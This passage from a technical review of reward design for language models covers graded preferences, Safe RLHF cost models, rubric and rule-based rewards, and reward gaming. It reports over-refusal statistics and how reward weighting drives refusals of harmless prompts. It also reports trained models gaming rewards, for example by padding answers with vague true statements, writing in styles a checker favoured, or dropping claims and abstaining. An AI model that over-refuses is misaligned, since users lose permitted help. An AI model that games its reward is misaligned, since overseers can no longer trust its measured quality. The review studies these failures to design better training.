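The researchers then changed DPO so that the gap in reward between two answers had to match the stated payment. In their most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, the payment-based method favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, while ordinary DPO, which uses only comparisons, did so 83.3% of the time.

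A larger experiment used a reward model to simulate the payments, and the payment-based method achieved a 50% higher average reward. This was close to a best case because the simulated payments were exact and the trained policy was scored on the same kind of reward.

With the real payments, the two methods chose the preferred answer about equally often on held-out pairs, but the payment-based method did better on the pairs that mattered more. The table shows results in percent.

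| Measure | DPO | Payment-based DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer chosen | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Same, style differences only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8 | 5.9 |

None of these tests measured harmful answers or over-refusal. Payments may also work better for helpfulness than for safety. A bomb recipe would usually hurt people other than the person asking for it, so an annotator who thinks like a customer could put too low a price on leaving it out.

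### Recording how much better

It takes less work to keep the comparison and add a few words, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Several developers have done this, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use the extra information in training.

For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse − m)

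Here σ is the logistic function, and Meta tried m = 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the preferred answer's reward is already higher by 1, the loss is 0.31 for a negligible preference and 2.13 for a significant one, so the significant preference pushes the two rewards further apart. Of the other two methods, one multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, and the other replaces a certain win with a probability such as 95% or 75%. All three methods require someone to choose the numbers by hand.

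*Beyond Binary Preferences* instead learns the boundaries between levels from the data. For seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", it places six thresholds along the scale of reward gaps. The probability that a judge gives a label at or below a certain level is σ(threshold − gap). Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together and penalizes large thresholds, because both could otherwise grow without limit.

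Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on two datasets. They tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure whether reward models prefer the right answer. Their best version had the highest overall score in three of the six cases on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. On safety, it beat all three hand-tuned methods in five of six cases on RM-Bench but only two of six on RewardBench.

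On held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The researchers also report a figure of about 85% for validation data. Compared with plain Bradley-Terry training, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in the average gap could partly reflect a smaller reward scale, because penalising large thresholds also discourages large rewards.

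### Fewer accidents in the labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that finer labels can also help by reducing chance variation. They treat each label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first answer, so "slightly better" might mean 75%. They assume only that labels are right on average, however many levels there are.

If 80% of people would prefer the first of two answers, a two-level label is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.40. With a middle level of 0.5, the label can be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the standard deviation falls to 0.24, so the reward model has less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove that this lowers a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

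They tested the idea on two small models, using a larger reward model to generate labels with different numbers of levels. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Label | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding a single middle level. On data similar to the training data, however, all four kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy. The simulated labels were also right on average by design, whereas real judges might choose "slightly better" out of politeness or overuse the middle option.

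Setting a tradeoff requires knowing how much better an answer is, but this kind of strength measures only how likely people are to prefer it. Nearly everyone would prefer the answer without the spelling mistake, so even an exact probability would make that correction look as important as the medical one. Afsharrad and colleagues' levels come closer because judges say how much better an answer is, but "significantly better" can still mean different things for a poem and for a question about explosives. Both papers measure only how well reward models rank answers. Neither trains chat models with those rewards, so they can't show whether finer comparisons would change how often a model refuses.

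According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3 but merged the top two in training and discarded the other two, so it doesn't seem to have found all four useful.

### An imaginary answer on the boundary

Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, described in the previous section, requires a threshold between safe and unsafe answers, which comparisons can't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore collected both ratings and comparisons. Annotators marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers in each pair separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

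For a pair in which answer W is more harmful than answer L, the loss for the cost model C is

loss = −log σ(C_W − C_L) − log σ(s_W × C_W) − log σ(s_L × C_L)

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry comparison. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues also interpret those two terms as comparisons. They imagine an answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero, so labelling an answer unsafe is the same as judging it more harmful than the imaginary one. The binary labels give the comparisons the zero point they were missing.

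Judges also agreed more often when they assessed helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, but on only 61.7% of overall preferences. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less.

### Do comparisons make safe answers look unsafe?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons inflate the costs of harmless answers. When a judge compares two harmless answers, the judge has to pick one as more harmful, which raises that answer's cost. Comparisons can also outnumber labels, since five answers have five safety labels but form ten pairs. The comparisons could then outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer into the unsafe range. If so, finer data would make a model too cautious.

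The paper's toy example has a very safe answer with a cost of −0.9 and a slightly riskier answer that is also labelled safe. With two comparisons for every label, the best-fitting cost of the second answer is about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

But the loss in Safe RLHF includes both answers' safety labels with every comparison. An answer that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times, so the comparisons don't outnumber the labels. With one label for each comparison, the best-fitting cost in the same example is −0.45, which is well within the safe range. The example also fixes the safer answer's cost at −0.9. If training could lower that cost too, it could satisfy all the comparisons and labels at once. A real cost model can't set every score independently, so it may still misjudge safe answers, but this doesn't follow from the number of comparisons alone.

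One example shows more directly that the Safe RLHF cost model misjudges safe answers. A prompt asked how a character in a book could realistically pick a lock, and the answer was that it can't be done without a lockpick and that one should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this answer 0.80 (unsafe), apparently because of the words it contained.

Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, including safe ones that contained alarming words. They compared it with the older cost model on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. The classifier classified 786 answers as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of them. The cost model classified 94 as safe, of which 86 were, so it flagged at least 628 safe answers as unsafe.

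This gap is almost too large for caution to explain. On XSTest, reviewers counted 179 correct refusals among the Safe RLHF model's responses to dangerous prompts, but the cost model classified only 14 of them as safe. Even an overcautious cost model should rate a refusal as safe. Dai and colleagues had also found that most answers from their trained models were on the safe side of the boundary. A mismatch in the threshold, the input format or the version of the cost model might explain some of the gap.

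More importantly, the older cost model's flaws didn't make the policy refuse harmless prompts much more often. Reviewers found that the Safe RLHF model responded properly to 221 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, and the model trained with the new classifier to 225.

The new policy beat Safe RLHF in direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, with a win rate of 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness. But Pandit and colleagues changed the training data, the classifier and the penalty for unsafe answers together, and they acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of the classifier and the penalty. They also acknowledge that a binary label loses information about severity. In Dai and colleagues' own test, by contrast, a classifier did worse than the cost model. Neither result settles whether labels alone are better than labels with comparisons.

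Binary labels could also lead to excess caution. Pandit and colleagues labelled an answer unsafe if it contained anything that could assist misuse, whatever the user's intent, which is a strict rule for dual-use requests. When they raised the penalty weight to 30, all the answers counted as safe, but many borderline answers became much less helpful.

Comparisons between harmless answers can still encourage refusals, even when every answer stays on the safe side of the boundary. Suppose a careful answer has a cost of −1 and a bare refusal has a cost of −3. Both are safe, but if the cost is subtracted from the reward, the refusal gets a needless two-point advantage. Peng and colleagues' version of Safe RLHF avoids this by counting every cost below zero as zero.

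### How finely can judges grade?

All of this assumes that a rating means roughly the same thing each time. To test this, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had the same answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, both rated from 1 to 7 and compared directly. The order implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons in 58% of cases for human judges and 59.4% for GPT-3.5.

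Those figures overstate how often judges reversed themselves. If a judge gave two answers the same rating but preferred one when comparing them directly, that counted as a mismatch. Such ties were probably common, since about 80% of answers were rated above 4. Judges also disagreed with each other a lot when they used the same format. In direct comparisons, one judge's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when one side said "equal".

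The format did seem to change what judges paid attention to, though. Human judges tended to rate answers higher when they were packed with information, but preferred accuracy when comparing two answers side by side. Switching from comparisons to ratings may therefore change both what the reward measures and how finely it measures.

The same problem affects tests of which format works better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several answers. Each did better when people judged the results in the format it was trained on. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained system improved on the original model by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the rating-trained system was slightly ahead, gaining 5 points to the other's 4.

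A model judge can produce a probability along with its choice, which looks like a finer label without extra work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles. They used its probabilities as soft labels, which worked much better than recording each choice as 0 or 1. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

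When they asked the judge to reason before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, because the written reasoning had usually already stated which answer was better. They limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, since the trained model otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4. If nearly every probability was at one extreme, the limit turned most labels into either 40% or 60%, making them nearly binary again but with much less certainty.

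More recent evidence on model judges also gives no simple reason to prefer a longer scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Agreement between the models' average ratings and the students', where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Judges could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment varied the range of numbers, not the number of available levels. The best scale also depended on the task, with 0 to 10 working best for answers to open-ended questions.

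The type of judgment mattered more than the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, the models' agreement with one another was 0.963 for toxicity but only 0.632 for answers to open-ended questions and 0.573 for summaries. The students were much more consistent on the last two, at 0.899 and 0.930. When a model rated the same items again on a different scale, its toxicity ratings also changed less than its ratings of open-ended answers.

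This raises some doubt about the usual practice of labelling safety coarsely and helpfulness finely. The models graded toxicity more consistently than quality on these items, so fine distinctions in helpfulness scores deserved less trust than those in toxicity scores. But Li and colleagues drew their toxicity items from a dataset of statements about social groups, which are probably easier to judge than a long, careful answer to a dual-use request. The model judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit tended to disagree on borderline answers of that sort.

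## What happens when one judgment is split into many criteria?

Judges often agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones, and separate labels give a model more information about what it got wrong. But splitting a judgment also creates a weighting the developer may not have intended. If every criterion is worth one point, an objective with twelve criteria counts for twelve times as much as an objective with one. In the study that measured refusals most directly, yes-or-no rules led to far less over-refusal than human ratings, though the two setups also differed in other ways.

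### Smaller pieces of text or more kinds of quality

Researchers use "fine-grained" to describe either labelling smaller pieces of text or labelling more kinds of quality, two of the changes described at the start. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also separates the two, since every item on a long checklist can still apply to the whole answer.

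Much of this work goes back to Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. One of their experiments changed only how much text each reward covered. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue prompts without toxic language, using an automatic toxicity score P from 0 to 1. The coarse reward was 1 − P for the whole continuation. The fine one gave each sentence

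P(text before the sentence) − P(text including the sentence)

These sentence rewards add up to the coarse reward, apart from a constant, because the intermediate scores cancel, but the model receives each part of the total at the sentence that changed the toxicity. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one. This average fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the coarse reward and 0.081 with the fine one. The fine reward also produced more fluent text than the coarse one. The same tool scored toxicity in training and in the test, so some of the gain may be specific to that tool.

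### Three reward models for one answer

The other experiment changed both the length of text and the kinds of quality. A small T5 model answered factual questions using passages supplied with them. Annotators marked the errors in sample answers, and the researchers trained three reward models on their marks:

- The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, depending on whether it is free of irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text.
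- The facts model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, depending on whether the passages support it.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer a continuous score.

The reward was a weighted sum of three terms, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. For comparison, the same annotators judged pairs of answers on overall quality, and the researchers trained a single reward model on those preferences. Each kind of annotation took about six minutes per question.

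The policy trained with three reward models made fewer factual errors and wrote more relevant answers. Annotators found its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, it won 61 of 200 comparisons (30.5%), lost 49 (24.5%) and tied the rest. The difference between wins and losses could easily be due to chance.

The reward models differed more clearly. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs and the overall preference model in 57.2%, not far above guessing, so the narrower judgment seems to have been easier to learn.

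Wu and colleagues then changed the weight on relevance and kept the other two fixed. The table gives the automatic scores from the three reward models.

| Weight on relevance | Relevant parts | Correct sentences | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

With a higher weight on the relevance model, the language model answered the question directly and drew less on the passages, so its answers were shorter, less complete and less accurate. When the researchers removed the relevance model, answer length rose to nearly 180 on the same measure because the language model copied large parts of the passages.

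### What a reward per sentence does to length

The facts model pays for every sentence, so the total depends on how many sentences there are. An answer with n sentences, of which a share p are correct, earns

0.5 × n × (2p − 1)

An answer with four correct sentences earns 2.0. An answer with ten sentences, two of them wrong, earns 3.0, so the longer answer scores higher despite its errors. On average, any extra sentence that is more likely to be right than wrong adds to the reward.

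The relevance score counteracts this. Suppose the model adds a true but irrelevant sentence with one comma, so that it counts as two parts. The sentence earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses the relevance weight twice. It lowers the reward by 0.3 at a weight of 0.4 and by 0.1 at a weight of 0.3, but raises it by 0.1 at a weight of 0.2. This calculation leaves out completeness, but it is consistent with the longer answers at the lowest weight.

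Scoring each sentence for safety could have the same flaw. If every safe sentence scores +1 and every unsafe one scores −1, an answer with nine harmless sentences and one dangerous instruction totals 8, while a two-sentence refusal totals 2. Averaging puts the refusal ahead, 1.0 to 0.8, but a dangerous sentence still lowers the average less in a longer answer. Taking the lowest sentence score gives the dangerous answer −1 and the refusal 1, regardless of length. The toxicity reward didn't have this problem because it was based only on changes in toxicity, so harmless padding added nothing unless it made the whole text look less toxic.

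### Yes-or-no rules about refusals

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied many small criteria to a model's refusals. Their content policy assigned each type of request one of three responses: an answer, a brief refusal, or a more sympathetic refusal for people at risk of self-harm. A language model then answered yes-or-no questions about what the model being trained had written, such as whether it refused, apologised, criticised the user or gave disallowed content. The reward used the probability of "yes", so the scores were continuous.

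The total reward was

helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the probability that a statement is true, or that the response belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "disallowed". Each type of response had 18 to 23 of these probabilities.

To find the weights, the team generated four responses of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the disallowed content. For each pair of better and worse responses, the loss was

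max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse one − total reward of the better one)

The loss reaches zero only when the better response's total score is at least 1 higher than the other's. The total includes the helpfulness score, so the fitting makes the safety weights large enough to outweigh helpfulness where necessary. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to refine the wording of the questions.

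The comparison model learned from human ratings of 1 to 7. A simplified version of the instructions was to give a perfect refusal a 7, subtract a point for each flaw, and give disallowed content a 1. A 5 therefore means the annotator found two flaws, but it doesn't record which two.

The table shows the results, in percent, of a blind evaluation by members of the research team. F1 combines the share of responses without unsafe content and the share of harmless prompts the model didn't refuse.

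| Training | Unsafe content | Over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4 | 1.9 | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 0.0 | 15.3 | 91.7 |
| With rules | 2.7 | 3.0 | 97.1 |

Training with rules gave the best balance as measured by F1, but it did not produce the safest model. F1 weights both failures similarly, and even the model trained without safety data scored higher than the one trained on human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, a separate guard model flagged 4.8% of responses from the model trained with rules and 1.2% from the one trained on human ratings.

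Splitting the judgment does not explain the whole difference. The first model trained on the human data refused every harmless prompt in the test set. Only a third of the harmless training prompts included a refusal marked as bad, so examples of good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The team added more examples of bad refusals before training the model in the table. The rules also applied directly to each response during training, whereas the human ratings influenced training only through a reward model.

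Two tests on a smaller policy come closer to isolating the rules. Adding them to the reward model trained on human data lowered over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3%, while unsafe responses rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. The team also replaced the fitted weights with simple hand-set ones, running from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied these by ten. (The headings for the two rates seem to be swapped in the paper's table, so the figures below follow its text.)

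| Weights | Unsafe content | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Set by hand | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Set by hand, times ten | 1.4 | 12.3 |

All three rewards use the same yes-or-no questions, yet over-refusal nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Changing the weights moved the model along the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, even though the grader judged responses just as finely in each case.

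### One safety criterion among thirteen

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models on rubrics written for individual prompts. Suppose a rubric has twelve helpfulness criteria and one for safety, each worth a point. Safety then carries 1/13 of the points, or about 8%. (Its influence on the update also depends on how much it varies between answers.)

A full but unsafe answer that meets all twelve helpfulness criteria scores 12/13, or 0.92. A safe partial answer that meets seven of them plus the safety criterion scores 8/13, or 0.62, and a bare refusal that meets one plus the safety criterion scores 2/13, or 0.15. The safety criterion would have to be worth more than five points for the partial answer to beat the unsafe one, and more than eleven for the refusal to do so.

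The imbalance can also favour safety. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents that use software tools, has three safety scores, for the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them and its final response, but only one helpfulness score. Each score comes from several binary criteria. If the four scores were weighted equally, safety would have 75% of the total weight. Similarly, anyone who replaces a safety question with three near-duplicates triples its weight, perhaps without noticing.

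Explicit weights show how much each criterion counts toward the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and label their importance. One version of the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, with weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall".

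None of these weights acts as a veto. If a rubric has three essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, an answer that falls into the pitfall but meets every other criterion still scores 0.86. To make one failure decisive, a developer would need a gate or a product, as in the rules for combining safety and helpfulness scores.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, propose a formula that reduces the hidden weighting:

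reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

Each group is averaged, so twelve required criteria are together worth 1, the same as a single one. If safety is the only penalty criterion and β is greater than 1 + α, an unsafe answer always scores below a safe one. But with five penalty criteria, violating one lowers the score by only β/5, so the number of criteria in a group still affects how much each one counts. The researchers, from the data company Surge AI, treated every criterion as required in their instruction-following experiment, so it didn't test the bonus and penalty terms.

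### Adding up points or grading once

A developer can also show the judge all the criteria and ask for one overall grade. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with grades from 1 to 10, and it gave the best results overall, ahead of the weighted sum. It raised scores on HealthBench by up to 31% compared with an overall grade given without a rubric. HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations graded against criteria that doctors wrote.

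A smaller experiment, which took both its training and test prompts from HealthBench, separates some of the reasons. Every reward in this table was a single overall grade from a model judge.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
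| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

The rubric helped even though the final label had no more levels than before. Here the criteria worked as instructions to the judge, and nobody had to add up points. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it probably favoured the models trained with them.

Importance labels made little difference. The score was 37.2% with the full rubric and 38.8% without the labels. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that these model-written criteria were too vague to catch real mistakes. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Most medical criteria can be met together, so this test provides little evidence about how to weight criteria that conflict, as safety and helpfulness can.

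When a judge gives a single grade, the judge decides how to weight the criteria, and a developer can't inspect that weighting. A single grade also carries little information about each criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates that when a judge compares two answers on K equally important criteria at once, the signal about any one criterion shrinks in proportion to 1/K². Each criterion accounts for only 1/K of the difference between the answers, and a noisy comparison reveals much less about a small difference than about a large one. With 13 criteria, the signal about safety would be about 1/169 of what a direct comparison on safety provides.

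### Treating criteria like exam questions

Two answers can meet the same number of criteria but not the same ones, and adding up points gives them equal rewards. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. It assumes that each answer has an underlying quality z and meets a criterion with probability

Φ(a × (z − b))

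Here b is the criterion's difficulty, a measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A small network predicts a and b from the criterion's text. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior assumption that most answers are near average.

If three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a = 1, and the prior is standard normal, an answer that meets only the two easier criteria gets a reward of about 0.34. An answer that meets only the two harder ones gets 0.25, because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of low quality. Summing the criteria would give both answers two-thirds of the points.

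Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with the method than with GRPO on summed points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that the method provides a better reward is still weak. The method was more clearly useful for saving money, since judging only the most informative half of the criteria gave almost the same score as summing all of them.

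Assuming that each answer has a single quality is a problem for safety, because it implies that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. But an answer about fireworks that meets "explains how the charge ignites" may be less likely to meet "leaves out operational detail". Under the same assumption, an excellent answer with one safety failure would look like a high-quality answer with one surprising verdict. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with explicit tradeoffs might need several quality scores.

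Their data also show that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the model and dataset, got the same verdict for every answer in a group. When points are summed, such criteria don't affect the GRPO update, just as a saturated score doesn't. In a rubric of thirteen criteria, perhaps three to six would affect it, and a safety criterion that every answer passes wouldn't be among them.

### Why designers prefer yes-or-no questions

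Two judges may agree about what is wrong with an answer but disagree about whether it deserves a 6 or a 7. With separate yes-or-no questions, they only have to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and a failed criterion shows what the model should fix. The total score can still be fine-grained, since thirteen equally weighted questions produce fourteen possible totals.

There is some evidence that splitting a judgment into criteria improves agreement between raters. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes one study in which replacing rating scales with yes-or-no criteria significantly improved agreement, and another in which human evaluators agreed more when they had a checklist. HealthBench also uses yes-or-no criteria, with 48,562 of them for 5,000 conversations. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed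 more about each type of error than about which answer was better overall. But these changes usually make the questions narrower as well as yes-or-no, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from having only two levels.

Vague criteria remain vague when they are phrased as yes-or-no questions. A judge asked "Is the answer complete?" still has to decide how complete it must be. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked 600 of GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity.

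The grader also has to be able to judge each criterion accurately. In Mu and colleagues' work, the smallest grader classified about 44% of the statements correctly on average, and the largest about 94%. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests, while safety stayed about the same. A weak grader mostly encouraged refusal, even though the rules penalised refusing harmless requests.

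### Criteria that are too small

Mehta and colleagues warn against splitting criteria as far as possible and aim for the smallest unit that still means something. If criteria are split further, the reward may favour answers that are confidently wrong but resemble the right one. For example, an answer could meet the criteria "names a drug", "gives a dose" and "says how often to take it" even though the dose is dangerous. This advice comes from experience; they didn't train models on rubrics split to different degrees.

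Splitting a judgment into separate criteria can make model judges agree less with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared model and human judgments of how well answers followed instructions. Replacing an overall rubric with separate criteria lowered GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human judgments from 0.536 to 0.167, and a Llama model's from 0.470 to 0.166. One possible reason, according to the paper, is how the separate scores were combined.

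In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four model judges decided how well reference texts supported an answer. On ASQA, the question set that Wu and colleagues also used, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate than splitting it into claims. The difference came mostly from partly supported answers. On another dataset, splitting was at least as accurate for every judge. Splitting may have done worse on ASQA because checking claims one by one makes it harder to notice what is missing.

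Splitting the text worked better in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested whether model judges could find errors in research agents' work. Judges consistently found more errors when they examined single steps or sections than when they examined everything at once. These errors are in specific parts of the text, as dangerous instructions usually are. Over-refusal more often involves what an answer leaves out, so it may be better to judge safety in pieces and helpfulness as a whole. None of these studies tested that combination.

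More criteria also mean more chances for a mistake. *RubricEval* (2026) notes that errors in individual verdicts carry over into the final score. How much they matter depends on how the verdicts are combined. Suppose ten safety criteria each wrongly fail a careful answer 2% of the time, independently. If the reward averages the criteria, the answer loses 2% of its safety score on average. If failing any one criterion marks the answer as unsafe, about 18% of careful answers fail, while bare refusals would still rarely fail. In the earlier example with a safety weight of 10, refusing had a higher average reward than a careful answer once false alarms passed 5%. Splitting the safety check into ten criteria that must all pass could therefore be enough to make refusal the better strategy.

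## Are graded rewards easier to game than pass-or-fail rewards?

Models can game both kinds of reward, but in different ways. With a graded reward, a model gains from any change that raises its score, even if the answer gets no better. Most of those changes don't affect a pass-or-fail reward, but neither do real differences between answers that both pass or both fail, so a model gains nothing by improving an answer that already passes. A strict pass-or-fail reward did less damage than graded ones in a comparison on factual accuracy, but the graded reward did better in the closest comparison on safety.

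### Padding and brevity

Suppose the reward is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. An answer with eight correct claims out of ten earns 0.8. Adding ten obvious truths raises the reward to 0.9 without fixing either error. The translation model that raised its readability score by answering in English is a more extreme example of this kind of shortcut.

If the reward is instead 1 when every claim is correct and 0 otherwise, the padding earns nothing, but leaving claims out raises the expected reward. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with twenty claims passes 36% of the time and an answer with five passes 77% of the time.

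A lenient line has a different weakness. If only half the claims must be correct, an answer with six correct claims out of ten gets full marks, much as answer B in the firework example does under a lenient safety label.

### A strict test of factual accuracy

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two Qwen3 reasoning models to make fewer factual errors. The reward was 1 if a checker found no contradictions between the answer and a set of documents, and 0 otherwise.

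The prompts came from real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, the researchers searched the web for each prompt and saved up to ten pages, dropping any prompt with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picked the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked the whole answer against those passages for contradictions.

The study compared the pass-or-fail reward with two graded rewards. VeriScore splits an answer into claims and gives the share that the documents support. The other is a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent. The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

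| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Pass or fail | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

VeriScore reduced errors in long answers almost as much as the pass-or-fail reward, but the model's AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues found that the model had learned to write vague, trivially true statements and to add correct but irrelevant information. The 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score also fell under VeriScore, from 41.7% to 38.4%, but rose to 43.0% under the pass-or-fail reward.

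The pass-or-fail reward did make answers shorter. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6), so the model mostly left out claims it had been getting wrong.

VeriScore differs from the pass-or-fail reward in more than its number of levels. It judges claims one at a time, and it gives no credit for a true claim if the saved pages don't happen to mention it. Three further rewards help to separate these differences:

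- The same checker gave a factuality rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict. The model learned to write in styles that the checker favoured.
- VeriScore became pass or fail, with a cutoff at 0.5. General quality still suffered.
- VeriScore counted only contradictions as errors. The model wrote true but less relevant statements.

The factuality rating is the best evidence that extra levels made gaming easier, because the graded and pass-or-fail versions used the same checker. The VeriScore cutoff shows that having only two levels wasn't enough to prevent gaming. An answer could pass with nearly half its claims unsupported, so strictness may have mattered as much as the number of levels.

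### What stops the model from always saying "I don't know"?

A model could get a perfect score by always answering "I don't know", because that answer contradicts nothing and so earns the full reward of 1, the same as a correct answer.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model abstained much more when the instructions allowed it. It declined 55.2% of questions on PopQA, which has short factual questions, and 27.5% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. When it did attempt a PopQA question, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before training. For GPQA, the figure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. These figures imply that correct answers fell only slightly as a share of all questions, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the researchers told the model to make its best guess, it was as accurate as before, so training hadn't removed that knowledge.

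Chen and colleagues credit the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. In theory, training with a reward r and a penalty of strength β ends with

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

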